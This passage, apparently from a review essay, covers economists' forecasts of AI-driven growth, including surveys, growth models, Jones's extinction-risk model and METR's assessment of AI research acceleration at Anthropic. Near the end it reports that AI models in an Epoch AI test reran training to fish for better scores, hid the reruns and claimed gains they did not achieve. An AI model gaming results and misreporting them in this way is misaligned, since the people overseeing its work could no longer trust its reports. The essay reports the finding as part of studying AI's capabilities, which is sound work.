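AI could do people a lot of good even if GDP grew slowly. If a free chatbot replaces an hour with a lawyer, the client may be just as well served, but the lawyer's fee disappears from GDP. Korinek and colleagues place no value on AI that people use for unpaid work at home, most of which GDP excludes anyway. A cheap pill that cured a common cancer would add years to people's lives but might raise output very little.

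The errors go in both directions. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that official statistics count the huge spending on AI equipment at once, which can overstate AI's immediate contribution. But companies often record the cost of training models as a running expense instead of an investment, and statisticians have trouble valuing data and algorithms, so the statistics may miss the wider gains in productivity.

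Trammell thinks the problem will grow. Once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves, prosperity might explode without an explosion in GDP. GDP might also explode without much gain in prosperity, if people kept spending heavily on things they already had enough of. Official figures might also miss a great deal of production. The terms of the bet in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* allow for misaligned AI systems that make huge amounts of goods for their own purposes. If those systems belonged to no country, gross world product might not include any of their output.

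A forecast of 15% growth in GDP must still be judged against official figures, so Moll could win the bet even if the world had changed far more than those figures showed.

### Safety when GDP barely moves

GDP is an average over everything people buy, but the danger from AI may depend on what a few of the most capable systems can do. Charles Jones made a similar point about attackers, who need to break only one link in a chain. Moll and Imas include damage from AI in their list of reasons for slow growth, so slow growth could even be a symptom of the danger.

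GDP data would also give a late warning. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, GDP, wages and employment hardly differ between scenarios until after 2027. A government that waited until it could tell the modest scenario from the extreme one in the national accounts would have about two years before unemployment approached 12%.

Slow adoption offers some protection, mainly against accidents in everyday use. If few essential services depend on AI, a faulty or hostile system can do less damage, and people have longer to learn how these systems fail. Slow adoption does little against deliberate misuse, or against a system that escapes its developer's control before anyone else has adopted it.

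Smith has come to doubt that the safety debate should focus on the intelligence explosion. Almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an explosion. Economists' evidence on diminishing returns is relevant to those questions, but it has little bearing on how dangerous AI could become through ordinary progress. An AI that can disable a power grid is just as dangerous after five years of steady improvement as after five weeks of explosive improvement, although five years would leave more time to protect the grid.

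## What surveys show about economists' beliefs

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year, both for the late 2020s and for the late 2040s. Moll and Imas argue against explosive growth, but their baseline of 4–5% a year is almost twice that. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist forecast only 3.5% for the late 2040s. Halperin and Trammell, who co-wrote the paper, have also written about models in which growth explodes, so they are unlikely to have designed the questions to produce low numbers.

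### Who answered

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest studied AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. They then removed 26 who did not meet the criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably explains much of the low response, although experts earned $100 an hour.

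The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, calls the 69 respondents "leading economists". That description is generous, since only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners, and 37% had published in one of the top five economics journals. The respondents were younger and had fewer citations than the full group invited. Only 35% were from North America, though the questions were about the American economy.

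Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists from underrepresented experience levels and continents, which lowered the growth forecasts somewhat. But weighting can't correct for interest in the subject. An economist who thinks AI hardly matters has little reason to spend a working day on it, so the profession as a whole may expect even less from AI than this sample did.

### What the scenarios described

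Each person estimated the likelihood of three scenarios for AI in 2030, then forecast growth in each. The table gives the economists' average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

| Scenario for 2030 | Examples | Probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all five-day programming jobs; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
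| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance programmers and can cut years of research to months or days; robots can help in any home or factory | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| All things considered | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Economists therefore put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%. Their low growth forecasts do not come from expecting AI to stall. If an economist with these median views became certain of rapid progress, they would raise their growth forecast for the late 2020s by less than one percentage point.

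The economists surveyed are also less dismissive of AI than their 2.5% growth forecast suggests. Of nine official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two that extend to the late 2040s predict 1.3% and 1.6% for that period. The economists seem to expect AI to make up for the slowdown that official forecasters predict. The difference between 2.5% and 3.5% growth is also considerable over 25 years. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast.

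According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms used it. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. In many of the growth models economists use, AI like that would eventually produce growth far above 3.5%. The median economist must have either thought the models leave out something important or imagined weaker AI than the scenario described.

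Some evidence supports the second explanation. In written comments, people who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Slower robotics would leave people doing physical work, which could become the weak link that holds back everything else. In the rapid scenario, AI also surpasses people at only "most" tasks, and in weak-link models the difference between most and all can determine whether growth explodes.

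None of the scenarios describes an intelligence explosion. The rapid scenario includes AI researchers, but it only describes abilities in 2030, so respondents had to imagine the next two decades. Someone who expected AI to keep improving itself until 2045 was answering a rather different question about the late 2040s than someone who expected it to level off in 2031.

The survey also showed people a chart of past growth beside the question, and Karger and colleagues suspect this may have kept forecasts too close to the historical record.

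### Economists and AI experts

| Median forecast of annual growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–49, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–49, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

AI experts and economists expected the same growth for the late 2020s. They differed most about the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. This disagreement is serious, because an economy that grew by 5.3% a year for 20 years would end up about 40% larger than one that grew by 3.5%, but neither rate is close to explosive growth.

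The AI experts' forecasts are also far below the 10–15% Dario Amodei has mentioned. Karger and colleagues chose company staff at random, so executives who make bold public predictions may not represent their employees' views. This is uncertain, though, because the sample included only 27 company employees.

A median can obscure the views of people who take an explosion seriously, so Karger and colleagues also asked each person for a growth rate they thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the median economist said 7%. A quarter of economists said 10% or more, and a quarter of AI experts said about 16% or more. So a sizeable minority in both groups thinks that, if AI progresses rapidly, growth could be well above any rate the United States has sustained since the Second World War.

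In a scenario of rapid progress, economists' median forecast was that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050. They expected labour's share of income to fall from about 55% to 45%. In growth models with full automation, labour's share falls towards zero, so the 45% forecast is another sign that economists were imagining an economy in which people still do much of the work.

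### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham thinks the dispute is mostly about what AI will be able to do. In ten of the fourteen forecasts he lists, AI adds between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. It adds 2.5 and 2.8 points in two others, and 18 and 30 points in the two models in which AI can eventually do all work.

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), his notes from a conference on AI, Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts assume AI's abilities won't grow. Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, in effect extrapolate from what AI can already do. If they assumed machines could do everything, they might get much larger numbers too. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

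Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by working out why the economists' forecasts varied. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, combined the distributions, and divided the total variance into four parts. They treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
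| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance reflects individual economists' own uncertainty, since they gave wide ranges. The second and fourth rows measure disagreement among economists. For the late 2020s, disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI accounts for roughly fifty times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress.

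That ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because it follows largely from the economists' belief that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. With so small an effect on growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes the forecast by only about 0.13 points. Economists' growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differed much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

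The result can reverse if people expect AI to affect growth more. In a hypothetical example that Karger and colleagues use to explain their method, one forecaster expects growth of 8% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, and gives rapid progress a 40% chance. The other expects 6% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, and gives it a 10% chance. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its economic effects for only 3%. People who expect an explosion are more like these two forecasters than like the economists in the survey.

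Adding the AI experts to the economists leaves the result almost unchanged, but few of those experts expected explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in the combined distributions to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. The cap is reasonable for describing typical opinion, but it makes the method much less useful for explaining a dispute about growth of 20% or 30%.

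They also acknowledge that two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may have very different AI systems in mind, in which case the method counts a disagreement about AI as one about economics. They think the effect is small because the written comments described broadly similar systems.

A simpler comparison supports their side better. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. The rapid scenario describes AI that can do far more than that by 2030, and firms would have about 15 years to adopt it before the late 2040s. The median economist still expected growth of 3.5%. Different views about what AI will be able to do in 2030 can hardly explain a gap that large. Coey also attributes most of the divide to views about economics, because economists regard weak links as a serious limit on growth.

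Cunningham's explanation fits published forecasts better than it fits the survey answers, because forecasters often have to assume a fixed level of AI ability before they can calculate anything. The survey asked economists to suppose that AI becomes much better, and most still expected fairly ordinary growth.

Cunningham found a similar pattern on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where people expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends. He warns that combined forecasts can look smooth because people disagree or are unsure. If 30 out of 100 forecasters expected growth of 30% and the other 70 expected 2%, the median would be 2% and the average above 10%.

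### Starting beliefs

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the disagreement may instead come from what each side believed before it started thinking about AI. Its author, a sceptic, observes that the sceptics and the people who expect a radical break in history have failed to persuade each other, and that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

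To see how this could happen, suppose one person starts with a 1% probability of explosive growth and another with 50%. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. If they reason correctly, the first moves to about 2% and the second to about 67%. Neither has ignored the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 49 to 65 percentage points. To reach 50%, the first person would need evidence 99 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

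Little of the evidence about an intelligence explosion is nearly that strong. Growth models depend on disputed assumptions, and estimates of β for AI software fall on both sides of the boundary between an explosion and a slowdown. So people's conclusions will depend heavily on their starting beliefs, which may depend in turn on which history they have in mind. Some economists in the survey doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. Someone who starts from Kremer's or Hanson's much longer record already believes that large accelerations happen.

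This explanation makes the disagreement more reasonable, but it doesn't make both sides right. People can still argue about which history is relevant, and someone who starts from a probability of 1% has to defend it as much as someone who starts from 50%.

The choice of participants also makes experiments in persuasion hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe and had them examine each other's arguments. At the end, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that they were bound to still disagree, because the organisers had picked the most sceptical superforecasters and the most worried AI safety experts. That explains why the groups started so far apart, but it doesn't fully explain why discussion did so little to bring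 them together. The reader also suggested that good forecasters may already have found the best arguments on both sides. The exercise was also about catastrophe, and people can agree about growth while disagreeing about danger.

### Whether opinion is changing

Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness" but had begun to take its threat to jobs seriously. Economists can worry about jobs without expecting faster growth, and the surveys so far can't show how common either view has become.

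The Clark Center polls a panel of prominent American economists and has asked them whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most of the panel agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. The panel includes many more famous economists than Karger and colleagues' own survey. But the Clark Center asks whether panelists agree with a statement, not what growth rate they expect, so an economist who expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth and one who expects it to add five could give the same answer.

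The nearest thing to a measurement of change comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts every month. In February 2026 it used a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and gave slow progress 25% instead of 40%. (The 14% for rapid progress given earlier is an average, which a few high answers pull up.)

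Growth forecasts moved much less. For the late 2020s, the median was 2.5% in both surveys. For the late 2040s, the forecast from the panel's economists rose from 2.5% to 3.0%, and their forecast under rapid progress rose from 3.5% to 4.0%.

Karger and colleagues call this early evidence that people may be expecting faster AI progress, but the two surveys covered different economists. The panel was made up of economists who specialise in AI, whereas nearly two-thirds of those in the main survey worked on growth and technology more broadly. The main survey was still running when the panel answered, so the two were at most a few months apart. Asking the panel the same questions again could show whether the same economists change their minds. Both surveys ended by early March 2026, before Anthropic reported how quickly AI was taking over the company's research and development.

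## Why economists began to take the argument seriously

Hanson's paper on machine intelligence was still unpublished twelve years after he wrote it. But in the summer of 2026, the American Economic Association's *Journal of Economic Perspectives* ran a symposium on AI, with an essay by Charles Jones as the first article (Conversable Economist 2026). The essay cites Davidson's 2021 report and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, neither of which appeared in an economics journal (Jones 2026, Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来*).

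In the years between, AI got much better, and economists put the argument into growth models. Foundations and companies began to fund work on it, and researchers started to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. These changes overlapped, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But their order rules out some explanations, and a few economists have said why they began to take the argument seriously.

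### Interest before ChatGPT

Anton Korinek turned to the economics of AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, recounts that Korinek spent his early career on financial crises but had long been interested in neural networks. He changed subject when he was watching AI improve quickly and had just become a father. Before he joined the University of Virginia, he warned his future colleagues that his research was moving towards AI, and they supported him. One department's support is weak evidence about the whole profession, but it doesn't fit the idea that economists had to hide an interest in AI.

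A few other economists were working on the subject too. Nordhaus drafted his tests for a singularity in the same year. In 2017 the NBER held a conference in Toronto on the economics of AI. Its papers included Aghion and colleagues' model of automated research and a paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI and inequality. Trammell and Korinek's review followed in 2020.

Chatbots did not start economists' interest, but earlier progress in AI may have. By 2015, neural networks had become much better at recognising images and speech, and Selman thought this had changed many AI researchers' minds. Korinek gives much the same reason for his own move.

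### What newer systems changed

Far more economists joined the debate after 2022, and by 2024 Acemoglu and Aghion were publishing rival forecasts. Jones writes in his essay that he finds the scenario of accelerating growth interesting because its early stages are already visible and none of the later steps looks impossible.

In one early stage, AI makes programmers more productive. Jones cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than any human applicant on a two-hour test the company used to hire engineers. He also cites METR's measure of the length of software task that AI completes half the time, which rose from 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours in mid-2026. From June 2024 to mid-2026 it grew 65-fold, doubling about every four months.

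According to the blog Future Economist, Jones told an audience in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's development over the last few years. That is a good reason to trust them more about AI, but a weaker reason to trust them about GDP, where Kurzweil's forecast failed even though computers kept improving.

Better AI also doesn't explain why some economists took up Good's argument in particular, since others worried mainly about jobs. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that more than 200 economists and prominent people in AI called in July for action on social and economic disruption. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. That number is surprising given his forecast of a productivity gain of less than 1% over a decade, but machines can displace workers without speeding up research or growth.

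### Models that were ready when economists looked

Hanson's experience shows that a formal model was not enough to get economists' attention. But once they became interested in AI for other reasons, it mattered that models already existed. In 2026, Jones could cite his own work with Aghion from nine years earlier when he wrote that standard growth theory produces accelerating growth, in some cases above 10% a year, if machines come to do nearly everything.

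Putting the argument into growth theory also changed the questions. Good asked whether a machine could design a better machine, while growth theorists ask how large β is and how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Economists who reject Good's conclusion can still help to estimate both. The sceptics benefited too, because the weak-link argument follows from the same equations.

A model also lets economists study an outcome they don't expect. Jones has done this with human extinction.

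### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones was studying dangerous technologies well before ChatGPT. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he studied an economy whose inventions can save or end lives. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to another year of life, so they may sensibly accept slower growth for safety.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should continue for as long as

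g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts v at 6, and people should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on θ, which in Ramsey's formula measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

| θ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
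|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | × 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | × 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | × 1.3 | 2% |

If θ is 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if θ is 2, they would stop within five years. Economists disagree about θ over at least this range, so the model can't be used to decide whether to build such an AI. It does show how people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI cures diseases, because the value of additional years of life falls more slowly than the value of additional income.

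In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. During the COVID pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing it would be worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations. Future Economist compares a growth economist who wants to pay for restraint to a Keynesian who argues against stimulus in a recession. The comparison is a little unfair, since Jones was already making a case for safety before modern chatbots existed.

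Jones could have done all of this work without thinking an explosion likely. Its timing suggests that better AI gave him a new use for tools he already had.

### Grants, meetings and university posts

Funding for the subject also arrived before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson when he wrote his 2021 report. It gave grants to Epoch AI, which built the GATE model, and to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where Trammell worked when he and Korinek issued the first version of their review. A foundation worried about AI risk therefore paid for a good part of the literature that economists later cited, though the wider profession took little notice of it until AI improved.

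The NBER's 2017 conference covered the economics of AI in general. In September 2025, the NBER held a workshop on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. That month, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto released *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* as an NBER working paper. It lists nine "grand challenges", including growth, innovation, income distribution and safety risks.

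Such an agenda matters because economists pay close attention to where an argument appears. A doctoral student can now write about explosive growth and cite an NBER paper that proposes such research. But the agenda came almost three years after ChatGPT, so it was more likely a result of economists' new interest than its cause.

Universities and governments have followed. Korinek co-directs an initiative on transformative AI at Virginia that he says is aimed at "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI". Jones and Brynjolfsson have recruited postdoctoral researchers at Stanford. Most of Europe is behind, in Future Economist's view, because economics departments there use AI to win public money for posts in traditional fields. But Britain has set up an AI Economics Institute under the Nobel Prize winner Simon Johnson. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the institute has agreements with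 more than thirty firms to get data on how they use AI at work, and planned a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories.

These institutions still reach only a minority of economists. Jones gave his Berkeley lecture in a series on AI risk, and hardly any economists with doctorates attended.

### Economists on an AI company's payroll

Korinek now leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, and Jones has joined the company too. In the author's note to his journal essay, which the Chinese translation reproduces, Jones says that Anthropic approached him about a job after the essay was finished and in proofs. He adds that from June 30, 2026, he would be on leave from Stanford and the NBER and work as a paid Anthropic employee.

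This is a conflict of interest, but the dates suggest that it had little influence on the essay. Jones issued the working paper in January, five months before the job began. His February slides already set out the same two scenarios, one in which AI accelerates growth and one of "business as usual", and cited Anthropic's hiring test. The essay also does not repeat Amodei's forecast of 10–15% growth, but this is only weak evidence of independence. An AI company may gain if people believe its product will transform the world, but it may also gain if governments believe the transformation will be slow.

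The conflict matters more for what Jones and Korinek write from now on. Outsiders can check the algebra in a growth model regardless of who paid for it, but they can't so easily check an employee's choice of β or a result based on confidential company data. Open Philanthropy's grants raise a similar problem, because its staff already had views about AI when they commissioned the research.

Korinek had worked on AI for about a decade and Jones had published on its risks before either took the job, and a company that wants this kind of research will hire people who already do it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the money produced their beliefs. A more practical worry is that few economists know the subject well, and fewer will be free of ties to AI companies if the companies keep hiring them.

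### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research is the least likely of the four explanations, because most of that evidence is recent. METR released its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026, after economists had written their models, the NBER had held its workshop and Jones had published his essay. The assessment could still change what economists believe.

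METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

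| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's own capabilities index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, a pace that doubled would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that the historical rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

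The result surprised some people who follow AI closely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

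That extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising, which economists dispute. A single doubling is not an explosion, and it could happen even if weak links severely limit research. If σ is 0.3, AI that took over 38% of research tasks could at most double research effort, which would then stay at that level until AI took over more tasks.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

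The redactions cover the data an economist would want most: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Economists need estimates of algorithmic progress to calculate β for AI software, and evidence on bottlenecks would help show how well AI labour can replace scarce computing power. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind that finding.

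Anthropic's reason is believable, and few companies would have given METR access. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague checked that person's work. Even so, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it would like, and economists are not used to accepting results on that basis.

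The evidence is weaker without the internal models. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. People inside the company may therefore have much better grounds for expecting an explosion than they can share. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

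METR has also begun to produce evidence from randomized experiments, which economists prefer. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave researchers eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, this difference is much less likely to reflect the researchers' own skill. But the pilot tested only one task, which had a clear measure of success. It also compared two AI models, so it can't be used to calculate how much faster people work with AI than without it.

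### AI that does research alone

Fable 5 did much worse when working without a person. Epoch AI gave it and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips and asked them to invent a new way to improve a trained model. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the results as underwhelming in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with one that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

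On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups, so people would have to check everything they produced, which would use up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

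Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably been trained on descriptions of the human method, but they still failed to match it. This suggests that models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies from July in which agents again did the engineering themselves but could not produce acceptable answers to open-ended questions.

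These findings are consistent with METR's. AI can make human researchers much faster while people still choose the questions and notice when a result is worthless. Economists would call those tasks weak links. But a test of one invention can't show how long they will remain weak links. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and write that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

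Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, made the best-known sceptical case of the autumn on the economics blog Noahpinion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he argues that maintaining the current pace requires exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

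That gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found. Their figures imply that the loop would need to be at least 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. So two careful estimates of the same thing differ by a factor of three or more, though both put the loop below the threshold. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens his case that the pace has not picked up, but METR did not measure whether the loop could sustain itself. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

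### More study, less change in belief

Economists have changed what they study much more than what they expect. For example, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a symposium on AI and accepts that AI is improving very quickly, but on his blog, Conversable Economist, he gives "strong reasons" to think AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two.

Jones thinks the future probably lies between his two scenarios, and that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removed almost all the weak links. He warns that much of what he writes may turn out to be wrong. His scenario of ordinary growth is based on the same 150 years of American data that made economists doubt an explosion, and on the fact that electricity took decades to have its full effect.

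Opinion about the technology has changed most. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected considerable progress in AI but growth of only 2.5%. Windfall Trust reports that prominent economists split almost evenly when the *Wall Street Journal* asked them whether AI was already reducing employment. Noahpinion says that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human mental work, "is certainly here", but that the world has hardly changed. The weak-links theory predicts this combination. Someone who expects an explosion can answer that firms have not yet had time to adopt the technology.

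Korinek looks at the same flat statistics as most of his colleagues but draws a different conclusion. He told Cole that fully automated AI research could bring "a really significant growth explosion" within as little as three years. He also said that "you can't really see AI anywhere yet" in the macroeconomic data. He puts more weight on investment in AI, which he says has grown 2.5-fold in each of the past two years. He argues that the spending on data centres would be hard to justify if AI stayed as it was last year. That spending is evidence of what investors expect from AI, and they may be wrong.
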